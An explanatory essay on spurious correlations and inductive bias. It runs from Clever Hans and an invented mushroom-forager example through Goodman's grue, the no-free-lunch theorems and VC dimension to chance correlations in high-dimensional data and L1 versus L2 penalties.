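# Spurious correlations: telling relevant from irrelevant information when data are limited

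## What makes a feature relevant and a correlation spurious?

A spurious correlation is, roughly, an association between two things in observed cases when neither causes the other. The British statistician Karl Pearson introduced the term in 1897, and psychologists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers now study the problem too, often under other names. It affects every learner, meaning any person, animal or program that forms expectations from examples. Features are the properties of a case that a learner could use to predict an outcome. When examples are few, several features may predict the outcome about equally well, but only some of them will keep doing so when conditions change.

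### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans became famous for doing arithmetic. His owner, Mr. von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher, and Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He also seemed to read German, tell the time and pick out the discordant note in a chord. Von Osten charged no admission, and Hans answered strangers even when his owner was away, so fraud seemed unlikely. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that they had found no tricks.

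The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested the horse under controlled conditions, which he describes in *Clever Hans* (1911). He first varied what the questioner knew. He showed Hans numbered cards and had him tap the numbers. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time when nobody present had seen it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when both men knew both numbers.

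So Hans was getting his answers from the questioner. To find out how, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the trials where he could see the questioner and 6% of those where he could not. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been less clear, because Pfungst often could not tell whether Hans had looked round the edge. Hans was right in 72% of these doubtful trials, so anyone who counted them as blind trials, as von Osten did, would have concluded that he did not need to see.

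Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent his head and trunk very slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Once Pfungst knew the movements, he could make Hans fail by holding still and make him tap any number by moving on purpose.

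Hans's successes at ordinary exhibitions could not show whether he was adding or watching for a jerk of the questioner's head. The questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view, so Hans would have tapped the same number either way. Trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer could separate the two explanations. Hans had done badly in some of these before Pfungst arrived, but his admirers discounted the failures, saying that the sensitive animal noticed the questioner's ignorance, lost respect for him and played games. Von Osten also taught in strict order and never asked a question ahead of the lesson. Pfungst remarks that if von Osten had asked for the logarithm of 1000, he would have been surprised, because Hans would have found it no harder than anything else.

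### The forager's mushrooms

The terms are easier to define with an invented example (real mushrooms follow no such rule). A forager is learning which mushrooms in her forest are poisonous. The poison is a purple pigment in the spores, so every mushroom with purple spores is poisonous and every mushroom with yellow spores is safe. To see the spores, she has to leave a cap on a sheet of paper overnight. She can see the cap's colour at once, and in 99 out of 100 mushrooms in this forest, a red cap goes with purple spores or a brown cap with yellow spores.

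The outcome she wants to predict is whether a mushroom is poisonous, and her two features are cap colour and spore colour. Psychologists who study people and animals usually call features cues. Spore colour is the core feature because it determines the outcome in the task as intended, and still does when conditions change. "Leave the red ones" is a shortcut, a rule that works on the examples she has seen because of an association that may not hold in the next valley. The hundredth mushroom, with a brown cap and purple spores, is an exception case because the shortcut and the core feature give different answers about it. A questioner who didn't know the answer created an exception case for Hans in the same way.

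If she learns from a basket of twenty mushrooms, there is about an 82% chance that it contains no exception, in which case both rules fit everything she has seen. Which rule she learns then depends on her inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. She might favor the cap simply because it is easy to look at.

### Where spurious correlations come from

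Some spurious correlations are accidents of the sample. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, give the example of the phase of the moon and air pollution, which are correlated in one small set of measurements but not in a fresh one. A learner who compares many features will find more of these accidents. Quantities that drift over the years can also correlate without being connected, and Yule (1926) called such cases "nonsense-correlations" in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*. The statistician Ronald Fisher's favourite example of a correlation that nobody could think was causal was between apple imports and the divorce rate, according to The New Atlantis' *Correlation, Causation, and Confusion*.

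Other correlations come from a confounder, a third factor that influences both the feature and the outcome. American Scientist's *What Everyone Should Know about Statistical Correlation* suggests that if countries that eat more chocolate also have more highly educated people, the reason may be that richer countries can afford more of both. In the forager's forest, the confounder could be a mineral in the soil that reddens caps and also promotes the purple pigment. Her shortcut fails where the mineral is absent and something else reddens the caps.

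Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, retells Pearson's own 1897 case using measurements of three skull bones. The measurements are grouped in threes at random, so they are uncorrelated. But if the first and second in each group are divided by the third, the two ratios correlate at about 0.5, because a large third bone makes both ratios small and a small one makes both large. If all three measurements vary by the same proportion of their average, with relative variance v², each ratio has a relative variance of roughly 2v², half from its own bone and half from the divisor. The ratios share only the divisor's part, so their correlation is about v² divided by 2v², or one half.

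In *Spurious Correlation*, the economist Herbert Simon (1954) generalized from such cases, arguing that nobody can tell a genuine correlation from a spurious one by looking at the two variables alone. We also need other variables and enough assumptions to determine how the whole system works. The correlation is genuine if the original two variables are causally related in that wider system.

A correlation can also come from how the cases were gathered. Suppose that the mushrooms in one forest are tall and mostly poisonous, and those in another are short and mostly safe, but height is unrelated to poison within each forest. If a forager pools the two harvests, tall mushrooms will be more likely to be poisonous than short ones. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* proves that when two uncorrelated records with N₁ and N₂ cases are pooled, the sum that determines the correlation equals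 N₁N₂/(N₁ + N₂) times the difference between the records' averages on the first variable, times the difference between their averages on the second. The sum is zero only if the records have the same average on at least one variable. Pearson thought that a correlation from such a mixture "may properly be called spurious" (quoted in the lecture slide *Pearson's Shock*). One could equally call the forest a confounder here, so the line between confounding and pooling is not sharp.

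Selection can also create a spurious correlation within a single population. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models a person who collects film reviews. Suppose the word "amazing" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, but the collector rejects a fraction r of the negative reviews that contain it. The collection then has 1 − r negative reviews with the word for every positive one, so the positive share of reviews with "amazing" rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r). If the collector rejects half of the negative reviews with the word, the share is two thirds. A chance correlation tends to fade as the sample grows, but this one persists because the share converges on two thirds as the same collector gathers more reviews.

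### Two meanings of one word

Pearson already used "spurious" both for correlations that come from shared divisors and for those that come from mixing groups. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, traces the history of the idea through the work of both men. The current dispute is mainly between two definitions.

On the causal definition, a correlation is spurious if changing the feature would not change the outcome. Painting a red mushroom cap brown, for example, leaves the mushroom just as poisonous. Simon's wording is broader because it requires only that the two variables be causally related for a correlation to be genuine. A rash is therefore a genuine sign of measles, even though removing the rash would not cure the disease. On the stability definition, a correlation is spurious if it fails in other settings, such as another forest, hospital or year.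 The forager's correlation between cap colour and poison is spurious on both definitions, which agree in most textbook examples.

These definitions disagree about tides and moonlight. Bell and Wang point out that tidal range and the brightness of the night are related because the phase of the moon governs both. The relation is nonlinear because tides are largest at both full moon and new moon, so very bright and very dark nights go with large tides and half-lit nights with small ones. Lighting the night artificially would not change the tides, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense. But it has held throughout human history, and Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides from moonlight reasonably well.

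How much such cases weaken the causal definition depends on how common they are. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives a reason to think they are uncommon. Complex systems tend to consist of separate parts, and a move to a new setting usually changes only a few of them. In language, how often things occur together tends to change, while the meanings of words stay much the same. Non-causal correlations mostly depend on these frequencies, so they are more likely to break than causal ones. The correlation in the tides example holds because the moon's orbit doesn't differ from one harbour to the next. A causal link is therefore a good guide to stability, though the two are not the same.

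Machine-learning researchers often don't settle on either definition. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, analysed 65 of them in depth, and found four senses of "spurious" in use. Some researchers call a correlation spurious when it is not relevant to the task, others when it does not generalize to unseen data, others when a human would not use it for the same job, and others when it does harm. One of their examples is spurious in all four senses. A program meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to rely on a small metal token that technicians place on the patient, because both the token's position and the rate of disease differed between hospitals.

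A feature can be spurious in one of the four senses and not in another. A faint lung texture that marks pneumonia in every hospital, but that no radiologist can see, would generalize perfectly without being human-like. A postcode might predict unpaid loans for decades, yet using it could still harm the people a lender turns away. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation counts as spurious is rarely a property of the data and mostly depends on what the developer intended. In the case of Hans, the jerk of the head was irrelevant to von Osten's aim of teaching arithmetic but highly relevant to a horse who wanted carrots.

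### Is every word a spurious feature?

The dispute is sharpest over language. Gardner and colleagues hold that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. If there are two possible labels, each should have a probability of exactly 0.5 given any single word. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

A small example shows that the condition can be met. Suppose that all reviews consist of "was great", "was awful", "wasn't great" or "wasn't awful", in equal numbers, and that the first and last are positive and the other two negative. Each of the four words then occurs in one positive and one negative phrase, so no word by itself helps predict the label, although the two words in a review together determine it.

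Real reviews are not balanced like this, because "amazing" occurs mostly in praise. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting reviews is right to use that correlation. But they object to treating the resulting score as evidence that the system understands language, since a competent speaker knows that "amazing" also appears in sarcasm and after "not". They have some evidence that this problem arises in practice. In SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled for how the second sentence follows from the first, they found many words that were correlated with one label too strongly for chance to explain. When they gave such words on their own to a model trained on SNLI, it assigned the matching label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher than it did for weakly correlated words.

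Eisenstein replies that this treats two different cases as the same. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with positive reviews because the reviewers like pizza. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Changing "pizza" to "movie" also leaves the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative.

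Eisenstein makes the point precise with a toy grammar in which reviewers write about pizza or sushi. A parameter α sets how strongly pizza correlates with praise, so that a share (1 + α)/2 of pizza reviews are positive. At α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive and the word "pizza" is highly informative, yet swapping it for "sushi" would not change any review's verdict. A word can also affect the verdict without correlating with it. If the grammar uses "was" and "wasn't" equally often in positive and negative reviews, neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the verdict, but changing either one still flips the meaning. A word must therefore correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but the correlation does not prove that it is. He argues that identifying spurious correlations also requires knowledge of the subject that the correlations do not contain.

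Eisenstein's seems the better account of what a learner should ignore. A reader who ignored "amazing" because it is sometimes sarcastic would lose part of the meaning. Gardner and colleagues' condition makes more sense as a standard for an exam, where the examiner wants no question that can be answered from one word.

Words like "not" change a sentence's meaning but don't determine the label on their own. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two properties of a feature. Its probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced in an example that has both the feature and the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that has neither. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. A positive review stays positive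 if Spielberg's name is replaced with another. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. If one sentence describes a sum that compounds over time and the next is "It will not grow", the two contradict each other, but a reader who cannot see the "not" cannot tell.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this is strict, since context can modify the effect of nearly any word. By this definition, "not" is spurious even though it is necessary. When they removed information about a necessary feature from a model's internal representation, the model's performance dropped significantly. Removing information suits a feature such as a director's name, but for "not", the model has to learn how the word combines with its neighbours.

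A usable definition can draw on both views. A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and an outcome that arises from chance, from a common cause or from the way someone gathered the data, and that need not hold elsewhere. Such a correlation can still be useful. The one between moonlight and tides is spurious by this definition, but a sailor without a tide table could still go by the moonlight, at some risk on cloudy nights. The correlation between the word "not" and contradiction is only partly spurious. The word reverses meanings, so part of the correlation is genuine. But Joshi and colleagues observe that the people whom researchers paid to write contradictory sentences often just added a "not", and the extra correlation this produced is spurious.

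## Can data alone show which features matter?

When a forager has a basket of twenty mushrooms, two rules usually fit all of them. A basket of a thousand would almost certainly contain an exception that rules out cap colour. But however many mushrooms she examines, some other rules will still fit all of them and disagree about the next one, so she needs something besides the examples to choose between them. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known argument for this in the mid-twentieth century, and others later proved related mathematical results.

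### Green and grue

Suppose every emerald anyone has examined has been green. It seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman introduces the word "grue", which he defines using some future time t. A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. An emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

Every emerald examined so far has been green, and t has not arrived, so every one has also been grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that each entry in a gemologist's notebook supporting "all emeralds are green" can be rewritten to support "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree. Yet the two hypotheses conflict about the first emerald examined after t, which will be green if the first is true and blue if the second is. Quine (1969) makes the puzzle more pressing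 by setting t at the end of today. Green and grue are perfectly correlated in the sample, and all the cases where they differ lie in the future.

Goodman argues that we cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. He introduces a companion word, "bleen", for things that someone examines before t and that are blue, or that nobody examines before t and that are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green". They would say that a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The two sets of definitions have the same form, so any formal test that favours "green" in our language would favour "grue" in theirs. Mentioning a time is also not always a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's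 *Projectibility* points out that cosmologists can properly generalize about what happened within 30 milliseconds of the big bang.

Goodman calls a predicate projectible if we can properly extend it from observed cases to new ones. His "new riddle of induction" is how to tell which predicates are projectible, and it also arises for ordinary words. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some reason to think that all copper does. But if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think that all the men in the room are, even though the two inferences have the same grammatical form.

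### The ugly duckling

A learner who expects things that are alike in most ways to be alike in the next way too still has to make a choice like the choice of words. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that overall similarity depends on such a choice. Without one, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, so his result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

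Take three mushrooms. The first is red and tall, the second red and short, and the third brown and tall. To measure how similar they are, we could count the properties that each pair shares, including every property that we can build from "red" and "tall" with "and", "or" and "not". If we treat properties as the same when they pick out the same mushrooms, there are eight, because each of the three mushrooms can be in or out:

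| Property | Mushrooms that have it |
|---|---|
| Red | First, second |
| Tall | First, third |
| Red or tall, but not both | Second, third |
| Red or tall | All three |
| Red and tall | First |
| Red and not tall | Second |
| Tall and not red | Third |
| Red and not red | None |

The first and second mushrooms share two properties, "red" and "red or tall". Each of the other two pairs also shares two. In general, with n objects there are 2ⁿ properties, and any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because a property true of both may or may not be true of each of the other n − 2.

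Some pairs become more similar than others only if some properties count for more. If "red" counts three times, the two red mushrooms score 4 and the other pairs still score 2. Calling "red or tall, but not both" artificial doesn't justify excluding it, because someone with a single word for it, say "rall", could define "tall" as "red or rall, but not both". Green and grue are symmetric in the same way. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made a similar point in 1985 when they noted that plums and lawnmowers share endlessly many properties, such as weighing less than 10,000 kg and weighing less than 10,001 kg.

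### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published results now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. These theorems show that if every possible labeling of the cases is equally likely, every learner has the same expected error on cases it has not seen. With two labels, that error is 50%, the same as for random guessing.

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the proof with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and found none tasty. The two remaining kinds are both hot and bright. Either one, both or neither could be tasty, which gives four possibilities. The table compares a learner who extends the pattern with one who does the reverse.

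| Untried kinds that are in fact tasty | Error if the learner guesses "neither" | Error if the learner guesses "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 100% |
| Only the smelly one | 50% | 50% |
| Only the other one | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Guessing that just one of the untried kinds is tasty also gives an average of 50%. The results from the first six bowls make no difference, because each untried kind is still tasty in half of the remaining possibilities. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show more generally, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, that with k equally likely labels the expected error is (k − 1)/k, or 90% with ten labels.

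Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, a common way to choose between algorithms, means testing each on data held back from its training and keeping the one that does best. On Wolpert's view, this has no better formal justification than keeping the one that does worst.

The weak point is the assumption that all labelings are equally likely. This seemingly neutral assumption amounts to supposing that a coin toss decided every label, so the seen cases carry no information about the unseen ones. Lattimore and Hutter remark that, under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. Wolpert argued that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the real world departs from the assumption in a way that suits that algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert himself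 has to justify the assumption, and that he has not done so. They seem right, since anyone who believed the assumption would already be certain that we can learn nothing from experience.

A weaker result holds without the assumption. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved a version of this in 1963. For any program that predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, one can build a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program gets every digit wrong, but a second program can get them all right by running a copy of the first and reversing its answers. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias that suits some situations better than others.

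### Familiar words and natural properties

Goodman's solution to his riddle is that people have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, which makes "green" what he calls better entrenched. If two hypotheses have the same record so far but conflict about new cases, he favors the one with the better entrenched predicate. This describes how people choose predicates but does not prove that they choose well. He thought no such proof was possible for any kind of inference, including deduction, and that the most anyone can do is adjust rules and judgments until they agree.

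Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argued that the solution still fails, offering one kind of counterexample to the theory as a whole and another to particular parts of it. *A query on entrenchment* raises a further obstacle, though it credits Goodman and his associates with ingeniously defending the theory against many attacks. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that it is no easier to find out which predicates are entrenched than which classes matter in nature. For example, people's past use of "green" doesn't show whether they meant green or grue, because everything they called green before t was also grue.

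Entrenchment also does little to help the forager, because "red" and "purple" are both old words with long records of successful prediction. Under Goodman's rules, when two hypotheses conflict and neither has the better entrenched predicate, she should project neither. This is cautious, but it leaves her with no rule for mushrooms where the two predictions differ.

Another answer is that some properties are natural, meaning that things which have them resemble one another whatever words people use. Green things are alike in colour, while grue things include both green and blue ones. Natural selection may even have given people and animals a rough sense of which resemblances matter, since an animal that grouped tigers with bushes would be less likely to survive. This explains why nobody is tempted by grue. It helps less with shortcuts, because a red cap is as natural a property as purple spores,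 and the learner still has to find out which natural property matters for poison.

### Short descriptions

Many scientists would say that "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis. Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations, and Ray Solomonoff gave it a mathematical form in 1964. His method assigns a weight of 2⁻ᴸ to every computer program that could have produced the data, where L is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. A very short program can print a million ones, but the record of a million coin tosses would probably need a program about a million bits long. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this method follows both Occam's razor and the advice of the ancient philosopher Epicurus to keep every theory that fits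 the facts, since long programs that fit the data still get some weight.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that if problems come from Solomonoff's distribution instead of the uniform one, some learner has an expected error below 50% on large enough problems. They call this result extremely weak. Exact calculation is impossible because no program can compute Solomonoff's weights.

A preference for simplicity can go wrong. For example, suppose we label each of the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, with its first digit. A learner who sees only the first eight strings sees the label 0 every time. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If coin tosses had decided which strings the learner saw, the learner would very probably have found the right rule. The learner has the same preference for simplicity in both cases, and only the way the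 examples were chosen differs. Neural networks also tend to prefer simple features, and the simplest feature that fits can be a shortcut.

The length of a description also depends on the language. In a programming language that has "green" and "blue" built in, defining "grue" takes extra code to check the date, while the reverse is true in a language that has "grue" and "bleen" built in. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. This amount is small compared with a long string of data, but Lattimore and Hutter admit that it can matter a good deal for short strings.

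The choice of language matters however many emeralds people examine. Evidence changes the relative weights of two hypotheses only if they assigned it different probabilities. Before t, the green and grue hypotheses predict the same observations, so their relative weights stay where the choice of language set them. A defender of Solomonoff could insist on a natural programming language, but that brings back the question of which properties are natural.

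### Learning relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the no-free-lunch results apply more narrowly than people suppose. The results concern learners whose only input is data. Many standard algorithms also need a model, a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. This set contains the user's assumptions about which features could matter. If the forager considers only rules about caps, for example, she can't learn that the spores matter, however many mushrooms she examines.

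The simplest such algorithm, empirical risk minimization, picks the rule in the set that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the set contains a finite number F of rules, and the n examples are independent draws from the same source as the future cases, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most √(ln F / (2n)). With 200 examples, this limit is about 13 percentage points for 1,000 rules and about 19 for a million. By the same mathematics, an algorithm that picked the rule with the most training errors would end up close to the worst rule in the set. So relative to a model, some algorithms are better than others. But no theorem can guarantee that the model contains a good rule, or that cases in the next valley come from the same source as cases in this one.

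Computer scientists have often cited learning theory in support of Occam's razor, and Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, accepts a version of the argument. But the simplicity he defends is a property of the whole set of candidate rules, not of any single rule. The usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the set can label in every possible way. For example, suppose the set contains every rule of the form "mushrooms taller than h are poisonous". By choosing h, we can label any one mushroom poisonous or safe. But no rule in the set labels the shorter of two mushrooms poisonous and the taller one safe, so the VC dimension is 1.

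A set of rules with a lower VC dimension needs fewer examples for the same guarantee. Unlike program length, VC dimension doesn't depend on how anyone writes the rules down. It can also differ from other measures of simplicity, such as the number of adjustable numbers. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one, α, but its VC dimension is infinite because the curves can oscillate fast enough to fit any labels on suitably placed points.

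None of this favours short rules over long ones, because, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl observed in 1978, any set with the same number of rules would give the same results, however complicated the rules were. Sterkenburg concludes that learners should express what they already know in as simple a set as they can, and that what they know limits how simple the set can be. A set with one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but it leaves nothing to learn. He also concedes that people who train neural networks rarely choose a set of rules this deliberately. They try different designs, each with biases that nobody understands well, so it is hard to say what assumptions are built into such a network.

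### Facts about emeralds

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the symmetry between grue and green undermines the riddle. Physicists can add a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere without changing how anything moves, and they treat the original and shifted potentials as descriptions of the same field. Norton thinks we should treat green and grue the same way if their symmetry is perfect. The two hypotheses would then either describe the same facts in different words or differ in a way nobody can express, and in either case no theory of induction should have to choose between them. In ordinary life, other facts distinguish green from grue, so the symmetry is not perfect and an induction can use those facts.

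Emeralds, for example, are green mainly because traces of chromium absorb some wavelengths of light and let others through, and nothing we know about chromium depends on whether someone examined the stone before a certain date. Someone who believed emeralds were grue would also have to revise the chemistry and optics. The copper and third-son examples differ in a similar way. Samples of a metal generally share their electrical properties, but men who happen to be in the same room don't generally share a birth order. This fact about metals justifies the inference about copper, which doesn't need a general rule that what holds of some holds of all.

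This view fits an older criticism of David Hume, who thought that all induction rests on the assumption that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1988 that every induction needs some assumption, but that Hume was wrong to infer from this that they all need the same one. The forager relies on beliefs about fungi and the gemologist on beliefs about crystals, and each can check those beliefs without defending the uniformity of nature as a whole.

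But people also learned about chromium and fungi by induction, and each of those inductions needed assumptions that rested on earlier ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that Norton can escape this regress, and their own defence of learning algorithms faces it too, because someone has to justify the model. Hume's problem therefore remains unsolved. However, a learner in the middle of an inquiry seldom has to solve it, because it already has some assumptions and can consider whether they suit its environment. Judging by colour, for example, works well for ripe fruit and for 99 out of 100 mushrooms in the forager's forest.

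## Why do irrelevant features look relevant in a small sample?

Suppose the forager records 10,000 yes/no facts about every mushroom she picks, such as whether it grew near a birch and whether she found it before noon. Suppose also that none of these facts has anything to do with poison. She may still find some that separate her poisonous mushrooms from her safe ones, and the number depends mostly on how many mushrooms she has.

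### The arithmetic of chance

If a coin toss determines whether an irrelevant fact is true of each mushroom, the fact will agree with the outcome on one mushroom half of the time, and on all of ten mushrooms with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024. Among 10,000 such facts, about ten will match the outcome perfectly by chance. With 20 mushrooms, the expected number of perfect matches falls to 10,000/2²⁰, or about 0.01.

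With n examples, p irrelevant features produce about p/2ⁿ perfect matches. To keep this number to at most a small δ, n must be at least log₂(p/δ), so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. With δ = 0.01, 10,000 features need 20 examples and 10 million features need 30. The bound on the error of empirical risk minimization contains the logarithm of the number of candidate rules for the same reason.

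Useful features seldom predict perfectly, so learners usually look for strong correlations instead of perfect matches. With n examples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically about 1/√n in size, and the largest among p irrelevant features is about √(2 ln p / n). Because these correlations are approximately normally distributed, the chance that one exceeds x/√n falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so about one in p will exceed it when x = √(2 ln p). With 10,000 irrelevant features and 100 examples, the largest correlation is about 0.43.

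That figure is slightly too high. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive a correction that subtracts ln(ln p) from 2 ln p, which lowers the figure to 0.40. The exact distribution for normally distributed data, given in *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017), puts the median at about 0.39. The formula fails when there are very few examples. For 10,000 features and 10 examples, the uncorrected version gives 1.36, but no correlation can exceed 1.

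Irrelevant features can look even more relevant when they are combined. In simulations with 60 examples, *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) found that the best combination of any four irrelevant features could correlate very highly with an unrelated variable. Fan and colleagues used data on gene activity in 90 people to try to predict the activity of one gene, studied in connection with nicotine addiction, from 47,292 other measurements. A standard method chose 25 of these, and the resulting predictions correlated with the gene's activity at 0.92. To test how high a correlation chance alone could produce, they replaced the gene's activity with random numbers and searched for the best-fitting combinations. With 23 measurements, the median correlation with random numbers was 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the real gene. Only combinations of two or three measurements did clearly better than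 chance.

A large sample can also contain very few examples of one outcome. A hospital might have thousands of scans but only five that show a rare disease. Hackstein and Bender (2025) point out in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* that a random yes/no feature has the same value in all n positive examples with probability 2^(1−n). The first example can have either value, and each of the others matches it half the time. With five positive scans, the probability is 1/16, so about 625 of 10,000 random features would have the same value in all five.

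The healthy scans can rule out many of these features, because a feature that appears in half of the healthy scans is not a sign of disease. But they help less with a feature that is rare in all scans, healthy or diseased, such as a copyright tag. If 1% of scans have a tag, there is about a 37% chance that none of 100 healthy scans has one. A tag that happened to appear on the diseased scans would then look like a perfect sign of the disease.

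### What more data cannot fix

Quadrupling a sample roughly halves the typical size of the chance correlations in it, but more data from the same source does not weaken a correlation that comes from a confounder. If a mineral in the soil makes mushrooms both red-capped and poisonous, sampling a million of them would only give the forager a more precise estimate of how often the two traits occur together.

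Hackstein and Bender tested such a case with images of lymph-node tissue. In their data, a feature identifying the hospital an image came from was present in 90% of the 100 positive examples and 10% of the negative ones. They then kept adding negatives. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of hospital and label, rose at first but dropped when negatives outnumbered positives 30 to 1, as the imbalance began to disrupt training. The model continued to rely on the hospital no matter how many negatives they added.

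In very large samples, confounding may be the usual reason for a correlation. The essay *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* argues that with enough data almost everything correlates with everything else, and cites the psychologist Paul Meehl's examples, which had samples of 50,000 and 57,000. It suggests that in a large network of causes, two variables can be linked by far more indirect routes than direct ones, though it acknowledges it cannot prove this.

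### Bias and variance

In a small sample, ignoring a feature that matters can make predictions more accurate. Suppose the forager wants to predict how much a mushroom weighs. Mushrooms average 10 grams on the north slope and 12 grams on the south slope, and the weights on each slope have a variance of 16. She doesn't know these figures and weighs two mushrooms from each slope. She could predict the weight of another mushroom from the average of the two she weighed from that slope, or ignore the slope and use the average of all four.

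A method's bias is the difference between its average prediction over all possible samples and the true value. Its variance is how much its prediction changes from sample to sample. The expected squared error on a new mushroom is the square of the bias, plus the variance, plus noise, which here is the variation between individual mushrooms that neither method can predict.

The separate averages are unbiased, but each uses only two mushrooms, so its variance is 16/2 = 8. The pooled average centres on 11 grams, which is off by 1 gram for each slope, but its variance is only 16/4 = 4. Leaving out the noise, its expected squared error is 1² + 4 = 5, compared with 8 for the separate averages. She therefore predicts better by ignoring the slope, even though it affects weight.

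She could also compromise by moving the pooled average a fraction w of the way towards the slope's own average. With n mushrooms from each slope, this leaves a bias of 1 − w and adds 8w²/n to the variance of the pooled average. The best fraction is then n/(n + 8), or one fifth when n is 2. The table gives each method's error, excluding the noise.

| Mushrooms weighed on each slope | Separate averages | Pooled average | Best compromise |
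|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) show the same trade-off in *Homo Heuristicus*, using a year of daily temperatures in London. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted those days better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted the other days best. Fitting chance patterns in a sample in a way that makes predictions worse is called overfitting.

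### Penalties that shrink or drop features

A weight is the number by which a model multiplies a feature, and statisticians often reduce variance by adding a penalty for large weights. Increasing a weight is then worthwhile only if it improves the fit to the examples by more than it adds to the penalty. An L2 penalty, as in ridge regression, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. An L1 penalty, as in the lasso, is proportional to the sum of their absolute values.

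L1 and L2 penalties both shrink weights, but L1 also tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the sum of absolute values by 0.01, as much as reducing a weight from 5 to 4.99 does. It lowers the sum of squares by only 0.0001, so an L2 penalty does little to push small weights all the way to zero.

The choice between L1 and L2 penalties matters when most features are irrelevant. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves that logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes) with an L1 penalty needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. With an L2 penalty, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features on some problems with a single relevant feature. This is because an L2 penalty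 doesn't favor rules that use one feature over rules that mix many. In an experiment with 100 examples and one relevant feature, the error with L1 stayed low even with 1,000 features, while the error with L2 quickly approached 50% as features were added.

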